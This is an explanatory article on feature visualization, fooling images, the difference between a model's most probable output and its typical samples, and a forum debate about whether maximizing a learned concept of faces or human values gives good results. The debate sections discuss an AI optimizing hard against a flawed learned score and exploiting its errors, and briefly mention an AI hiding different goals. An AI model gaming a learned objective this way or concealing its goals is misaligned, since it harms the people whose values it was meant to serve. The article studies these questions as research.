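# Maximized inputs as evidence about learned concepts: feature visualization, fooling images and strong guidance

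## Scoring a concept, sampling it and maximizing it

Feature visualization is a way of studying a trained neural network by making inputs for it. A researcher picks a number the network computes, such as its confidence that a picture contains a dog, and has a computer gradually adjust a picture until that number is as high as the search can get it. Some of the resulting pictures contain recognizable fragments of a dog, repeated many times. Others, known as fooling images, look like static or abstract patterns, yet the network assigns them to a familiar category with near certainty. Variants of the procedure exist for text and for the responses of cells in an animal's brain.

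Interpretability researchers use maximized inputs to work out what a network has learned. In debates over AI safety, people also cite these inputs as evidence that a network can be right about a concept in ordinary cases and badly wrong about the case it scores highest. If that were true of a learned version of human values, an AI that pursued those values as far as it could might bring about a world nobody wants. How strongly the inputs support this concern depends on the objective used in the search, and several different objectives have similar names.

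### Classifiers and scores

A classifier is a network that takes an input x and returns a number for each category on a fixed list. These numbers, called logits, can take any value. A function called softmax then converts them into probabilities that sum to one. Here, "score" means a logit, a probability, or any other number a network gives an input for a concept, such as the activation of a single neuron, the similarity between a picture and a caption, or the grade from a reward model (a network trained on human judgements to rate outputs). The learned concept is whatever in the network separates instances of the category from everything else.

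The choice of score affects what a search finds. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, point out that the easiest way to raise the probability of a class is often to make the other classes less likely, which need not make the picture more like the class. They got better-looking pictures by raising the logit instead, and Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, chose the logit for much the same reason.

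A classifier only needs to learn what distinguishes its categories. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) compares it to a person who can tell German from Portuguese by a few sounds but speaks neither. Such a person might hear Finnish and label it German or Portuguese with a probability close to 1, whereas someone fluent in both would notice that it is neither.

### Generative models and closeness to the data

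The fluent speaker corresponds to a generative model, a network trained to produce new examples that resemble its training data. To do this well, it has to capture, explicitly or implicitly, a probability distribution over inputs that has high density on realistic ones and low density on static. This distribution is called a prior when it is used to judge which inputs are realistic.

In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, two networks train against each other (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014, *Generative Adversarial Nets*). The generator turns random noise into an image, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a given image is real. (More loosely, "discriminator" can mean any network that judges inputs.) The ideal discriminator's score is p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), where p_data is the density of real images at x and p_g is the density of generated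 ones. An image can therefore score high because the generator hardly ever produces it. Once the generator matches the data, the ideal score is 1/2 for every image, except where both densities are zero and the score is undefined.

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) defined a process that adds a little random noise to an image in each of 1,000 steps, until almost nothing else remains, and trained a network to predict the noise in a partly noised image. To make a new image, their program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step. This prediction acts as a learned gradient of the data density, pointing towards more realistic images. After every step but the last, the program also adds fresh noise, so it samples from the range of realistic images instead of simply climbing to the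 most probable one.

"Close to the training data" can mean a short distance to the nearest training example or a high density under a prior. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) use distance in one result of *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Distance is exact but crude for pictures, because shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels can move it a long way in pixel distance and leave it just as realistic. Density fits the intuition better, but it comes from a trained network with faults of its own. Hein and colleagues cite reports of generative models that gave high density to inputs quite unlike their training data.

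### Four requests

Suppose someone has a face classifier and a generative model of photographs, and wants to see "a face". They could ask for at least four things.

1. A typical sample: an output drawn at random from the model's distribution of faces. It differs every time, and common kinds of face turn up more often than rare ones.
2. The mode: the single output with the highest density, the x that maximizes p(x|c), where c is the class "face". With many dimensions it can look unlike almost every sample.
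3. The maximizing input: the x with the highest score that a search can reach. Nothing in this request mentions realism. The usual method, activation maximization, computes how the score changes with each pixel, moves the pixels a small step in the direction that raises it, and repeats.
4. A draw from a tilted distribution: the prior reweighted by the score, in proportion to p(x) × p(c|x)^w. The exponent w is the guidance scale. At w = 0 the score has no influence. At w = 1 Bayes' rule gives back the ordinary distribution of faces, so the draw is a typical sample. Larger values favour inputs that the classifier is surer about.

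The second and fourth requests are easy to confuse. Olah and colleagues write that optimizing for a prior and a class probability together recovers a generative model of that class. Strictly, maximizing the product of the two finds a single point, the mode. To get a range of typical faces, the procedure has to sample, for instance by adding noise as it runs.

### Two classes on a line

An example with one-dimensional inputs shows how far apart the answers can be, even when the classifier is flawless. Members of class c follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. Members of a rival class follow one with mean −1 and variance 1, and both classes are equally common. Since the classes are equally common, the log odds for c, the logarithm of its probability over the rival's, reduce to the log ratio of the two densities:

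log [p(x|c) / p(x|rival)] = −(x − 1)²/2 + (x + 1)²/2 = 2x.

The squared terms cancel because the variances are equal. *Exponential Family Discriminant Analysis* (Lakkapragada, 2026) gives a general formula for such classes in any number of dimensions, and here it also yields a slope of 2 and an intercept of 0. No classifier can do better than this one, but it still mislabels about 16% of inputs because the two classes overlap.

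| x | Score (log odds for c) | Probability of c | Density of c relative to its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.61 |
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 99.75% | 0.14 |
| 6 | 12 | 99.9994% | 0.000004 |
| 10 | 20 | 99.9999998% | about 3 in a billion billion |

A typical sample of c lies near 1; 95% of them fall between about −1 and 3. The mode is exactly 1. The maximizing input does not exist, because the score rises without limit, and a search confined to values between −10 and 10 would return 10. No one who collected members of c would ever meet such a value. The score is nevertheless correct there: x = 10 is absurdly improbable under c, and it is some 485 million times more improbable under the rival. (The tilted draw needs a prior, whose falling density would keep the answer near the data.)

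A distant maximizing input therefore proves neither that a classifier errs on ordinary data nor that it behaves well there. For example, a second classifier's score might equal 2x up to x = 6 and fall steadily after that. Its maximizing input is 6, while the first classifier's is wherever the search has to stop, yet their scores differ on only about one ordinary input in seven million. More generally, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) proved in *Don't trust your eyes* that, without strong further assumptions, someone who knows a function's highest and lowest values and where they occur can conclude almost nothing about the function elsewhere. A straight line in one dimension is among the few exceptions.

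Image classifiers share the example's geometry. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) suggest in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* that, in a high-dimensional space, the region a classifier assigns to a class may be much larger than the area its training examples fill, so an input can lie deep inside the region and far from every example. Hein and colleagues proved a stronger result for ReLU networks, a common type whose units pass on positive values and set negative ones to zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many pieces, and within each piece every logit is a linear function of the input. An input moved outward in a fixed direction eventually enters a piece that it never leaves. From there, in almost every direction, one logit's lead over the others grows steadily and the probability of its class tends to 1. The theorem assumes that inputs can move outward without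 limit, but pixel values are bounded, so it does not apply directly to images.

The example's classifier is flawless only if every input comes from one of the two classes; otherwise its log odds are wrong. Suppose one input in a thousand comes from neither class and is equally likely to fall anywhere between −100 and 100. At x = 10, the odds are then about ten trillion to one that the input belongs to neither class. The probability of c now peaks near x = 3.55 and then falls sharply, instead of rising indefinitely. This barely changes the probabilities for ordinary inputs, but it moves the maximizing input from the edge of the search range to within three standard deviations of the class mean.

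A two-way classifier's output on distant inputs depends heavily on which alternative classes it has. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding a class and proves that a suitable one prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the data. Nguyen and colleagues similarly proposed that a model could also estimate p(x) and discount confident labels where p(x) is low.

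### Three explanations for a strange result

When a search returns an image that no person would accept as an instance of the concept, there are three possible explanations, and more than one may apply to the same image.

The learned concept may be wrong at the extreme, scoring ordinary inputs correctly but giving its highest scores to things that are not instances. The safety argument relies on this explanation, because it places the fault in what the network learned. Establishing it requires something other than the network to judge which inputs are instances, since the example shows that distance alone does not make a high score wrong. Gradient ascent, evolutionary search and different starting points should also all lead to high-scoring non-instances, which would make the search procedure an unlikely cause. Finally, the patterns in those inputs should not help label real data.

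That last condition separates an error from a real feature that people do not use. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) showed that standard datasets are full of patterns that predict the label well on real data but make no sense to people. The paper calls them non-robust features because a tiny change to the input can reverse them. A direct test is to label the strange inputs as the original network did, train a new network only on them, and try it on ordinary photographs. If the new network does well, the inputs contained something predictive.

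Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, add two signs that are easier to check: whether an input also fools copies of the network trained from other random starts, and whether it still fools the network after small crops, rotations and colour changes. Under such changes, slightly altered photographs from a standard attack kept their false label about 95% of the time, whereas about 86% of those built not to fool other copies went back to the original label. The researchers expect most cases to lie on a spectrum between the two. Fooling several networks is weaker evidence when an image is far from the data, because the networks can extrapolate in the same mistaken way. For example, any two straight-line classifiers fitted to the example above would give x = 10 a very high score.

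The strangeness may also be an artifact, meaning that it comes from the search method and not from the concept. Olah and colleagues trace part of the fine-grained noise in such images to network operations that skip or merge neighbouring pixels, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient that the search follows. One can test for artifacts by keeping the network fixed and either changing the search or editing the image. A pattern is an artifact if another search method reaches an equally high score without it, or if erasing it doesn't lower the score. Nguyen and colleagues ran such a test on images full of repeated motifs, because the program that drew them tended to repeat motifs anyway. Removing the extra copies lowered the network's confidence in many images, though only a little, so the program was not solely responsible for the repetition.

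Geirhos and colleagues propose comparing, layer by layer, the activity caused by an optimized image with that caused by natural images of the same class. A mismatch is good reason not to assume that the optimized image shows how the network handles ordinary photographs. It does not settle which explanation is right, because an input that exploits an error at the extreme could produce the same mismatch.

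## The dispute over the most face-like image

The best-known version of this problem concerns human faces. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) listed gaps she saw in the argument that advanced AI poses an existential risk (x-risk). Among other things, she challenged a claim by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that human value is "fragile". Yudkowsky argued that if a description of what people want leaves out just one component, an AI that optimizes for that description could produce a future worth almost nothing. For example, an AI with no notion of boredom might repeat one wonderful moment forever.

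Grace answered that this only shows what happens when a component is missing entirely. A network that learns from many examples is more likely to get many things slightly wrong. Faces are fragile in Yudkowsky's sense too, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face, but networks trained on faces don't leave out the nose. As evidence, she showed eight faces, not cherry-picked, from thispersondoesnotexist.com, which displays faces made by a neural network. She wrote that almost none of the site's faces are blatantly misshapen, although she once saw one made of neon green goo.

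In her view, an adult writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. She found it plausible that an AI that learned her values as well as networks learn faces would carry them out better than she does. She set aside the case where training accidentally produces an AI that has quite different goals and hides them.

Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied on Twitter with four short remarks, including "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". When someone asked what he meant, Soares granted that AIs can figure out what a face is, but said that if you ask them for the "faciest possible thing", the result doesn't look much like a human face. He added that this was one of many objections, and that another was whether anyone could aim an AI at a human concept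 at all.

Grace had compared values to faces in an earlier post, and a commenter there had already proposed this test, suggesting that someone find the image that most strongly triggers a cat classifier and check whether it looks like a cat. If it did, the commenter reasoned, the best possible world according to a learned version of human values might, by analogy, be pretty good too. But the commenter suspected that the noisy images in *Feature Visualization* had already shown that the answer was no.

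### Two readings of "most face-like"

The faces on the website are typical samples. Soares asked for a maximum but didn't specify which quantity to maximize, and the people who discussed his reply assumed different ones.

A commenter called cfoster0 took the request to be about the generator. A GAN's generator starts from a latent vector, a list of random numbers usually drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. The vector of all zeros therefore has the highest probability density, and cfoster0 proposed that a machine learning researcher would take the face it produces to be the "faciest" one. The commenter posted the image that one GAN, StyleGAN2-ADA, produces from this vector and described it as a perfectly normal human face.

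The most probable latent vector need not give the most probable image, though. Suppose a generator takes a single number z from a standard normal distribution and outputs x = e^z. The most probable z is 0, which gives x = 1. But the density of x peaks at 1/e, or about 0.37, and is 65% higher there than at 1, because the generator squeezes its outputs together at low values. An image generator can also squeeze some outputs together and spread others apart. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, asked about density in pixel space, the density of the images themselves.

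DaemonicSigil, another commenter, thought Soares meant the discriminator. On this reading, the discriminator's maximizing input is a better candidate for the most face-like image because the discriminator scores whether something is a face. The generator's most probable output is only the face most likely to turn up. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the discussion took place, pointed out that Grace's own examples came from a GAN. Anyone could therefore search harder for images that its discriminator rates as definitely faces, and Habryka expected the search to find "something horrifying".

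This reading has its own complication, because the discriminator of a GAN trained only on faces is never trained to distinguish faces from other objects, only photographs of faces from the generator's imitations. The face logit of an ordinary classifier is closer to what Soares described. cfoster0 had considered both kinds of score and asked why maximizing either should matter at all, since nobody uses an image model that way.

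### Sampling a concept and optimizing for it

Leo Gao, an AI safety researcher, answered that the relevant maximum depends on what someone wants the concept for. A person trying to write a really good essay cares about the essay that scores highest on their measure of quality, not the one that is most probable among human essays. Gao added that the most probable essay would be a single word, or one word repeated over and over if the calculation corrects for length.

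Jacob Cannell, who defended Grace's analogy, described it as a comparison between a function that turns noise into realistic faces and one that turns predicted futures into scores like those a person would give. He argued that since networks learn the first very well, they can probably learn the second. Gao objected that a face generator only needs to reproduce the distribution of faces, which is a very different standard from the one a score for futures has to meet. Such a score is useful only if someone selects futures by it, so it has to remain accurate when a search is looking for its highest values. The counterpart of a face generator would be a program that generates plausible futures without ranking them.

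Ege Erdil, a researcher who discussed Grace's article in a recorded conversation with Ronny Fernandez, guessed that at least one or two of every million faces from the website would look very unrealistic. A visitor who looks at twenty faces will almost certainly not see one. But if a score is wrong just as rarely, and rates a few non-faces above every real face, a thorough search for the highest-scoring image will return one of those non-faces every time.

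Cannell replied that Soares misunderstood how image generators work. Diffusion models had largely replaced GANs for producing images on request, and they sample from a distribution instead of maximizing how face-like an image is. More training computation just makes their images more realistic. Soares's remark would fit DeepDream, a 2015 Google program that repeatedly alters a picture to strengthen whatever a classifier detects in it. Gao accepted this account of diffusion models, but thought their success was weak evidence about a score that someone intends to maximize, precisely because diffusion models don't maximize.

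Gao and Cannell came closest to agreeing about guidance, which uses a classifier to steer a diffusion model towards a category. Gao described it as optimizing for faces while staying near the prior, and compared it to training a language model to write better essays under a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving too far from its original distribution of text. Gao agreed that staying near the prior keeps images realistic and that removing this constraint gives "terrible nightmare images". The method sacrifices quality for typicality, but this hardly matters for faces because they are common in ordinary photographs. Cannell agreed that a diffusion model produces bizarre images when the classifier's weight is too high, but regarded this as a badly chosen setting, like building a great AI and then crippling it.

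Erdil thought the problem was much more general than faces. In the conversation with Fernandez, Erdil recalled a talk about designing proteins with a classifier that predicts some useful property from a protein's structure. Simply holding the trained classifier fixed and adjusting the structure to maximize the prediction produces garbage. Erdil said GANs have the same weakness. If the discriminator stops learning while the generator continues, the generator eventually exploits a defect in the discriminator and produces images that are obviously wrong to a person.

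Cannell asked why anyone would freeze the discriminator, and whether the case for AI risk depended on people building something that works and then deliberately breaking it. Erdil answered that nobody uses the technique "precisely because people know it would fail", and that the example was meant to show the danger of connecting a powerful optimizer to a model that is unreliable outside its training data. Cannell replied that developers can keep retraining the discriminator as the generator improves. Cannell also thought a grotesque face was the wrong image of a dangerous failure, and that a better one would be a highly realistic picture of a corpse from a model asked for a happy child.

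The two sides mostly agree that samples look like faces and that unrestrained maximization of a discriminator does not produce faces. One commenter noted that Grace never claimed that discriminators can withstand such a search, only that a learned model of faces leaves out nothing important. A strange maximizing input wouldn't refute that claim, because it is about generators, and more good samples wouldn't answer Soares. The two sides still disagree about whether a future AI would use its concepts as a sampler does or as a maximizer does, and whether human values are enough like faces for either comparison to help.

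### Predictions that images can test

Fernandez observed that people are almost perfect judges of whether a picture shows a face. It is hard to imagine an image that looks like a face to everyone but isn't one, whereas a plan can look good and turn out badly. Faces are therefore a poor stand-in for plans, but anyone can check the claims about images by looking at the results. Six claims from the discussion are specific enough to test.

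1. The zero latent vector gives an ordinary face. cfoster0 made this claim about diffusion models as well as GANs, so one example from StyleGAN2-ADA supports only part of it. A distorted face from another well-trained generator would count against the general claim.

2. The result might change in pixel space. Krueger's request leaves the outcome open, and a GAN offers no direct way to compute the density of an image, so the test needs another type of model. If the densest image turned out to be a blur or a blank, the normal face at zero would be a consequence of measuring density in the latent space. Gao's one-word essay is a firmer prediction of the same kind for text.

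3. The discriminator's maximizing input doesn't look human. DaemonicSigil, who had not tried the experiment, expected something at least as weird as DeepDream's pictures, and also expected a generator to drift towards nonhuman images if its discriminator stopped training. Habryka and Erdil made similar forecasts. Cannell also expected poor images from maximizing a discriminator alone, so a strange result would not favour either side. A convincing face would surprise nearly everyone involved.

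4. A discriminator holds too little information to generate realistic images. Cannell's reasoning was that it learns only the boundaries between categories. If this is right, a strange maximizing input mainly reflects something that the network never had to learn, and adding a good generative model should fix it. Realistic faces obtained from a discriminator with no generative model would be evidence against Cannell. The experimenter would have to be careful about what else went into the search, because even a simple preference for smooth images supplies some knowledge of what photographs look like.

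5. Guidance can't easily produce a face that the prior doesn't already contain. Gao imagined training a diffusion model on every kind of image except those with faces in them, and then using a classifier to steer it towards faces. Gao predicted that getting good faces that aren't "weird and nightmarish" would be very fiddly or impossible. Success would suggest that a learned score can lead a generator somewhere new without wrecking the result. Failure would suggest that in ordinary guided images, the generator's own experience of faces does most of the work.

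6. The image that most excites a person's own face detector is strange too. Quintin Pope, another participant, expected an image optimized for the face-detecting circuitry of one particular human brain to be "pretty eldritch". Someone replied that cartoon faces, with their exaggerated features, may already be a step in that direction. If Pope is right, Soares's test would also fail a detector in the human brain, and a strange maximum would not by itself separate a machine's concept from a person's. The comparison has a limit, however, because strong activity in one circuit is not the same as a judgement by the whole person, who could look at the picture and say that it isn't a face.

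## The most probable output and the typical one

The first two of those predictions concern the mode, or most probable output. For outputs with many parts, such as images and texts, the mode can look unlike anything that random draws produce, even when the distribution is exactly correct. For a one-dimensional bell curve, by contrast, the mode is also a typical value.

### A hundred tosses of a biased coin

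If a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, because heads is the more likely result of each toss. That sequence is (0.6/0.4)^40, or about 11 million, times more likely than any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails.

In practice, nobody will ever see all 100 tosses land heads, because the probability is 0.6^100, or about 1 in 15 billion trillion. Only one sequence is all heads, while about 1.4 × 10^28 sequences have exactly 60 heads, and together those come up 8% of the time. Sequences with 50 to 70 heads come up 97% of the time. The most probable sequence has no tails, so someone who judged the coin by that sequence alone would wrongly conclude that it always lands heads.

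Information theory has a name for the sequences that do turn up. The entropy H of a toss is the average value of −log₂ of the result's probability, which for this coin is 0.971 bits. A sequence of n tosses belongs to the typical set if its probability lies between 2^(−n(H + ε)) and 2^(−n(H − ε)), where ε is a small tolerance. With 100 tosses and ε = 0.06, the typical set is exactly the sequences with 50 to 70 heads. All heads works out at 0.737 bits per toss, so it falls outside the set because it is too probable. With 1,000 tosses, the same tolerance covers 498 to 702 heads, and fewer than one run in a billion falls outside. As the number of tosses grows, the chance of landing in the typical set approaches 1 for any fixed tolerance. (Statisticians also use the term more loosely for the region where draws tend to lie, as *The typical set and its relevance to Bayesian computation* (2020) points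 out.)

### The face at zero

Continuous outputs behave in the same way. A StyleGAN latent vector normally has 512 independent numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The density is highest at the origin, where every number is zero. A vector's squared distance from the origin is a sum of 512 squares that average 1 each, so a typical vector lies about √512, or 22.6, from the origin. About 95% of draws fall between 21.2 and 24.0. The density at the origin is about 10^111 times the density at 22.6, but the region near the origin has very little volume, because doubling the distance multiplies the enclosed volume by 2^512. The chance that a draw lands within even 10 units of the origin is less than 1 in 10^92.

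The generator was therefore never trained on inputs close to the zero vector. That vector lies in the middle of the training inputs, which may be why the result is an ordinary face.

That face need not be the most probable image, as the example of x = e^z showed. If each image comes from exactly one latent vector, the change-of-variables formula gives its density:

log p(x) = log p(z) − log |det J|.

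Here J is the matrix of derivatives of the image x with respect to the latent vector z, and its determinant measures how much the generator expands a small region around z. Log p(z) is 256 higher at the origin than at a typical vector. If the generator stretches each of the 512 directions 1.65 times as much at the origin as it does around a typical vector, the extra stretching cancels this difference, since 512 × ln 1.65 is about 256.

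More basically, a GAN's images have no ordinary density in pixel space. That space has one dimension for every pixel value, and the GAN's 512 numbers can produce only a thin sheet of images within it. Even when a model has a density, the mode depends on how one measures an image. Recording brightness on a logarithmic scale, for example, can move the mode to a different picture without changing the samples.

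### Density models that favour the wrong photographs

Invertible generators, known as normalizing flows, do give every image an exact density. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They measured the density it gave to photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN.

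Glow assigned higher densities to the house numbers, which averaged 2.389 bits per dimension, than to CIFAR-10 photographs held out of its training, which averaged 3.464. Bits per dimension is −log₂ of the density divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density. Over the 3,072 values in each image, the gap amounts to a factor of about 2^3,300 in density. Images of a single flat colour had even higher densities, at 0.589 bits per dimension. Two other kinds of density model also assigned higher densities to the house numbers than to the photographs, as did an average of five separately trained copies of Glow.

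Nalisnick and colleagues looked at the two terms of the change-of-variables formula separately. The latent density alone ranked the datasets as one would hope, with house numbers a little lower, but adding the volume term to get the pixel density reversed the order. The volume term was not the whole explanation, because house numbers still had higher density when the researchers rebuilt Glow to make that term the same for every image. They concluded that the two datasets have similar average pixel values but that house numbers vary less around the average, which puts them nearer the dense centre of the distribution. Fading a photograph towards grey also raised its density. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the effect as particularly common when the unfamiliar data are simpler than the training data.

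### The densest images of a diffusion model

Those experiments compared existing images and did not search for the one with the highest probability density. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) came much closer to doing that in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*. Guidance also narrows the range of samples, and one proposal is that it works by avoiding low-density images. That proposal led them to ask what happens at high densities.

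Their sampler runs a diffusion model as usual from pure noise down to some intermediate noise level. It then looks for the mode, the most probable clean image given the partly denoised one. The researchers derived an equation that exactly tracks the mode as the noise decreases, provided that the mode moves smoothly. But for a 256 × 256 image, each step would take roughly 400,000 times as much computation as running the network once. They therefore dropped the terms that require most of this computation, which are zero if the data follow a normal distribution. The simplified method is the ordinary denoising procedure without the fresh noise that a sampler adds at each step.

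The images depended on the noise level at which the researchers stopped adding noise. A high level gave blank images, a moderate one gave cartoon-like drawings, and a low one gave blurry photographs. This happened with models trained on images of faces, churches and everyday objects, with no cartoons in the training data. Stable Diffusion 2.1, which removes noise from a compressed version of the image, also produced cartoons and blurs when asked for photographs.

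In the face model, ordinary samples averaged 1.01 bits per dimension and the blurry images averaged −4.01. The figure can be negative because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. Over the 196,608 values in each image, this difference makes the density of a blurry image about 2^987,000 times higher. Karczewski and colleagues also blurred real photographs of faces and found that more blur always meant a higher density. Across 1,344 sharp and blurred images, the model's density estimates had a 97% correlation with how little information each image contained, measured by compressed file size.

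Counting explains this, much as it does for the coin. The hair and skin in a sharp photograph could have differed in countless small ways, and the probability of that kind of picture is divided among all those variants. A smooth picture has few variants, so each one can be more probable than any single sharp photograph. The effect would appear even in a perfect model. If a camera adds independent, normally distributed noise to every pixel, the photograph of a given scene with the highest probability density is the one with no noise, which the camera will never take.

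The sampler finds much denser images than usual but is not guaranteed to find the densest. No one knows the true density of a photograph either, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from errors in the models. Still, the results are enough to judge the two predictions. David Krueger was right that the answer might change in pixel space, where the densest images found so far are blurs. cfoster0's claim that the zero vector gives an ordinary face holds for the one GAN in the example but probably fails for many diffusion models. If a sampler adds fresh noise at every step, its latent numbers include that noise as well as the starting image. Setting them all to zero means running the noise-free procedure from the beginning, and the closest test, which began from random noise, gave blank images.

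### Empty translations and repeated phrases

Units of measurement don't affect which text is most probable, because a language model gives every finished text an actual probability. But the mode is hard to find because there are so many possible texts. Most programs use beam search, which builds a text word by word and keeps only a fixed number of the most probable beginnings at each step.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the most probable translation of each of 2,169 test sentences under a model that translates from English to German. Each added word can only lower a text's probability, so their program could abandon any beginning that was already less probable than the best complete translation so far. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. The proportion rose with sentence length, to almost every sentence of more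 than 40 tokens (words or pieces of words). The most probable translations scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. Beam search with ten candidates scored 30.3, partly because it missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences.

In open-ended writing, a search for probable text often gets stuck in a loop. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, continue a news story about unicorns. With 32 candidates, beam search repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. With 64 or more, the most probable continuation it found was to stop at once. They also found that loops persist because each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable. Human writing, by contrast, mixes predictable words with surprising ones.

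Plain sampling failed too, because GPT-2 gave a little too much probability to tens of thousands of unsuitable words, and sampling picked one often enough to make the text incoherent. Holtzman and colleagues got the best text from a method between taking the mode and sampling without restriction. They sampled each word from the smallest group of most probable words whose combined probability reached a set threshold.

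### Whether a bad mode means a bad model

Stahlberg and Byrne regarded the empty translations as a serious error in the model. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, replied that a perfect model can have a bad mode if its training data contain even a trace of repetitive noise. ("MAP" is the technical name for choosing the most probable output.)

Their argument is arithmetic. Suppose a scientific paper has 2^100 equally good abstracts, and a small fraction of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead, such as an empty page. Nearly all the probability is spread over the 2^100 good abstracts, while the small remainder is spread over only ten bad outputs. Each bad output is therefore more probable than any good abstract if the fraction of bad examples exceeds 7.9 × 10^−30. If one example in a trillion is bad, a perfect model's most probable output is bad,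 but sampling from the model produces a bad output only about once in a trillion tries. For a short sentence with 20 good translations, by contrast, the most probable output stays good until a third of the examples are bad.

The mode can also be better than nearly every sample. Suppose every word of a 100-word story has a one-in-ten chance of a random spelling mistake. A typical story has about ten mistakes, and only one story in 38,000 has none. The mode has none, because the correct spelling of each word is the most probable one.

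Yoshida and colleagues extended the exact search to larger models. The first two rows below are from Stahlberg and Byrne.

| Model | Task | Inputs with an empty mode |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, base size | English to German | 51.8% |
| Transformer, big | English to German | 25.8% |
| MarianMT | Chinese to English | 57.7% |
| GPT-2, further trained on stories | Finishing a story | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | Answering instructions | 70.7% |
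| Alpaca (LLaMA-7B trained on instructions) | Answering instructions | 16% |
| Guanaco (LLaMA-7B trained for chat) | Answering instructions | 7.7% |

MarianMT's results on longer Chinese sentences support their explanation. As sentences got longer, the model gave the empty translation less probability, yet that translation was the mode more often, as one would expect if the number of good translations grows faster than the probability of an empty one shrinks. Model error may also contribute, since the big Transformer's much lower rate of empty modes suggests that a better model can help.

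If the only problem is that a few bad outputs are more probable than the many good ones, then excluding the bad ones should leave a good output as the most probable. The researchers tested this by searching for the most probable translation of an exact length, up to 12 tokens. When the required length was long enough, the results were nearly always fluent and relevant. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the empty translation had a probability of about 1 in 2,700, while the most probable 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", had a probability of about 1 in 15,000. Leo Gao's prediction that the most probable essay would be a single word, or one word repeated, is therefore right about the general tendency, but correcting for length doesn't always produce repetition.

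Conditioning on length alone was not enough for LLaMA-7B, because its modes also included copies of the prompt. The researchers therefore steered an approximate search with a classifier trained to recognize good answers. Human raters preferred the outputs of this search 55% of the time and those of ordinary beam search 30.5% of the time. This supports the argument less strongly, because the classifier learned from a reward model's scores and so favoured quality in general as well as excluding the bad outputs. All these models are also small and old by current standards.

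### How much a concept affects its mode

For a class c, such as "face", Bayes' rule divides the log density of an image into three parts:

log p(x|c) = log p(x) + log p(c|x) − log p(c).

The last part is the same for every image, so the mode depends on the image's general density and the classifier's confidence. A drop in confidence from near certainty to 1% subtracts less than 7 bits. In the face model, blurry images were about 987,000 bits higher in density than ordinary samples. If differences in a model of photographs in general are anywhere near that large, density almost entirely determines the mode, and the concept only excludes images for which the classifier's confidence is almost zero. A blank or blurry mode is therefore very weak evidence that the network has learned the wrong concept of a face.

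A strange mode can still reveal an error in a generative model if its probability under the model differs from how often that output really occurs. If professional translators leave a headline like the one about Thailand blank less than once in 2,700 times, MarianMT overestimates the probability of a blank translation. The error might be far too small for anyone to notice in MarianMT's samples.

On the discriminator reading, Nate Soares asked for the image with the highest p(c|x), which is neither the ordinary face at zero nor a blurry one.

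## Images optimized to activate a neuron or a class

The usual way to find an image that strongly activates a neuron or a class is activation maximization, which Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009. It uses a trained classifier and adjusts a picture step by step to increase the activation. With no other constraint, it mostly produces static, so much of the later work is about keeping the search near realistic images.

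### Climbing the gradient

Training a network means computing how its error changes with each weight and then adjusting the weights. Activation maximization uses the same calculation but freezes the weights and adjusts the image.

1. Choose an objective s(x). It can be the activation of one neuron, the total for a channel (one pattern detector applied at every position in the image), or the logit or probability of a class.
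2. Choose a starting image, such as random noise, or the average training photograph plus a little noise.
3. Pass the image through the network to get s(x), then work backwards to get the gradient ∂s/∂x. It has one entry for each colour value of each pixel, or 150,528 entries for a 224 × 224 image. Each entry is the rate at which the score rises as that value rises.
4. Move the image a small step uphill: x ← x + η ∂s/∂x, where η sets the size of the step.
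5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until a stopping rule applies.

Researchers choose when to stop the optimization. Zhu and Cangelosi always take 1,000 steps and *Feature Visualization* uses 2,560, while Nguyen and colleagues continued until the network's confidence reached 99.99%. None of these rules guarantees the highest possible score, because the score has many separate peaks and the search climbs whichever one is near its starting point. Different starting noise therefore gives different images of the same class.

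DeepDream uses the same procedure but maximizes the sum of the squared activations in a layer. The gradient of a squared activation a² is 2a times the gradient of a, so the units that already respond most strongly have the most weight in each update. Participants in the dispute over faces used DeepDream's pictures as a standard of weirdness, but those pictures don't maximize the score for a face or any other single concept.

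### Where the static comes from

Olah and colleagues found that plain gradient ascent on a neuron's activation gives an image full of noise and high-frequency patterns, meaning sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. Tuning the step size doesn't help. A long run shows some of what the neuron detects, but the noise still dominates.

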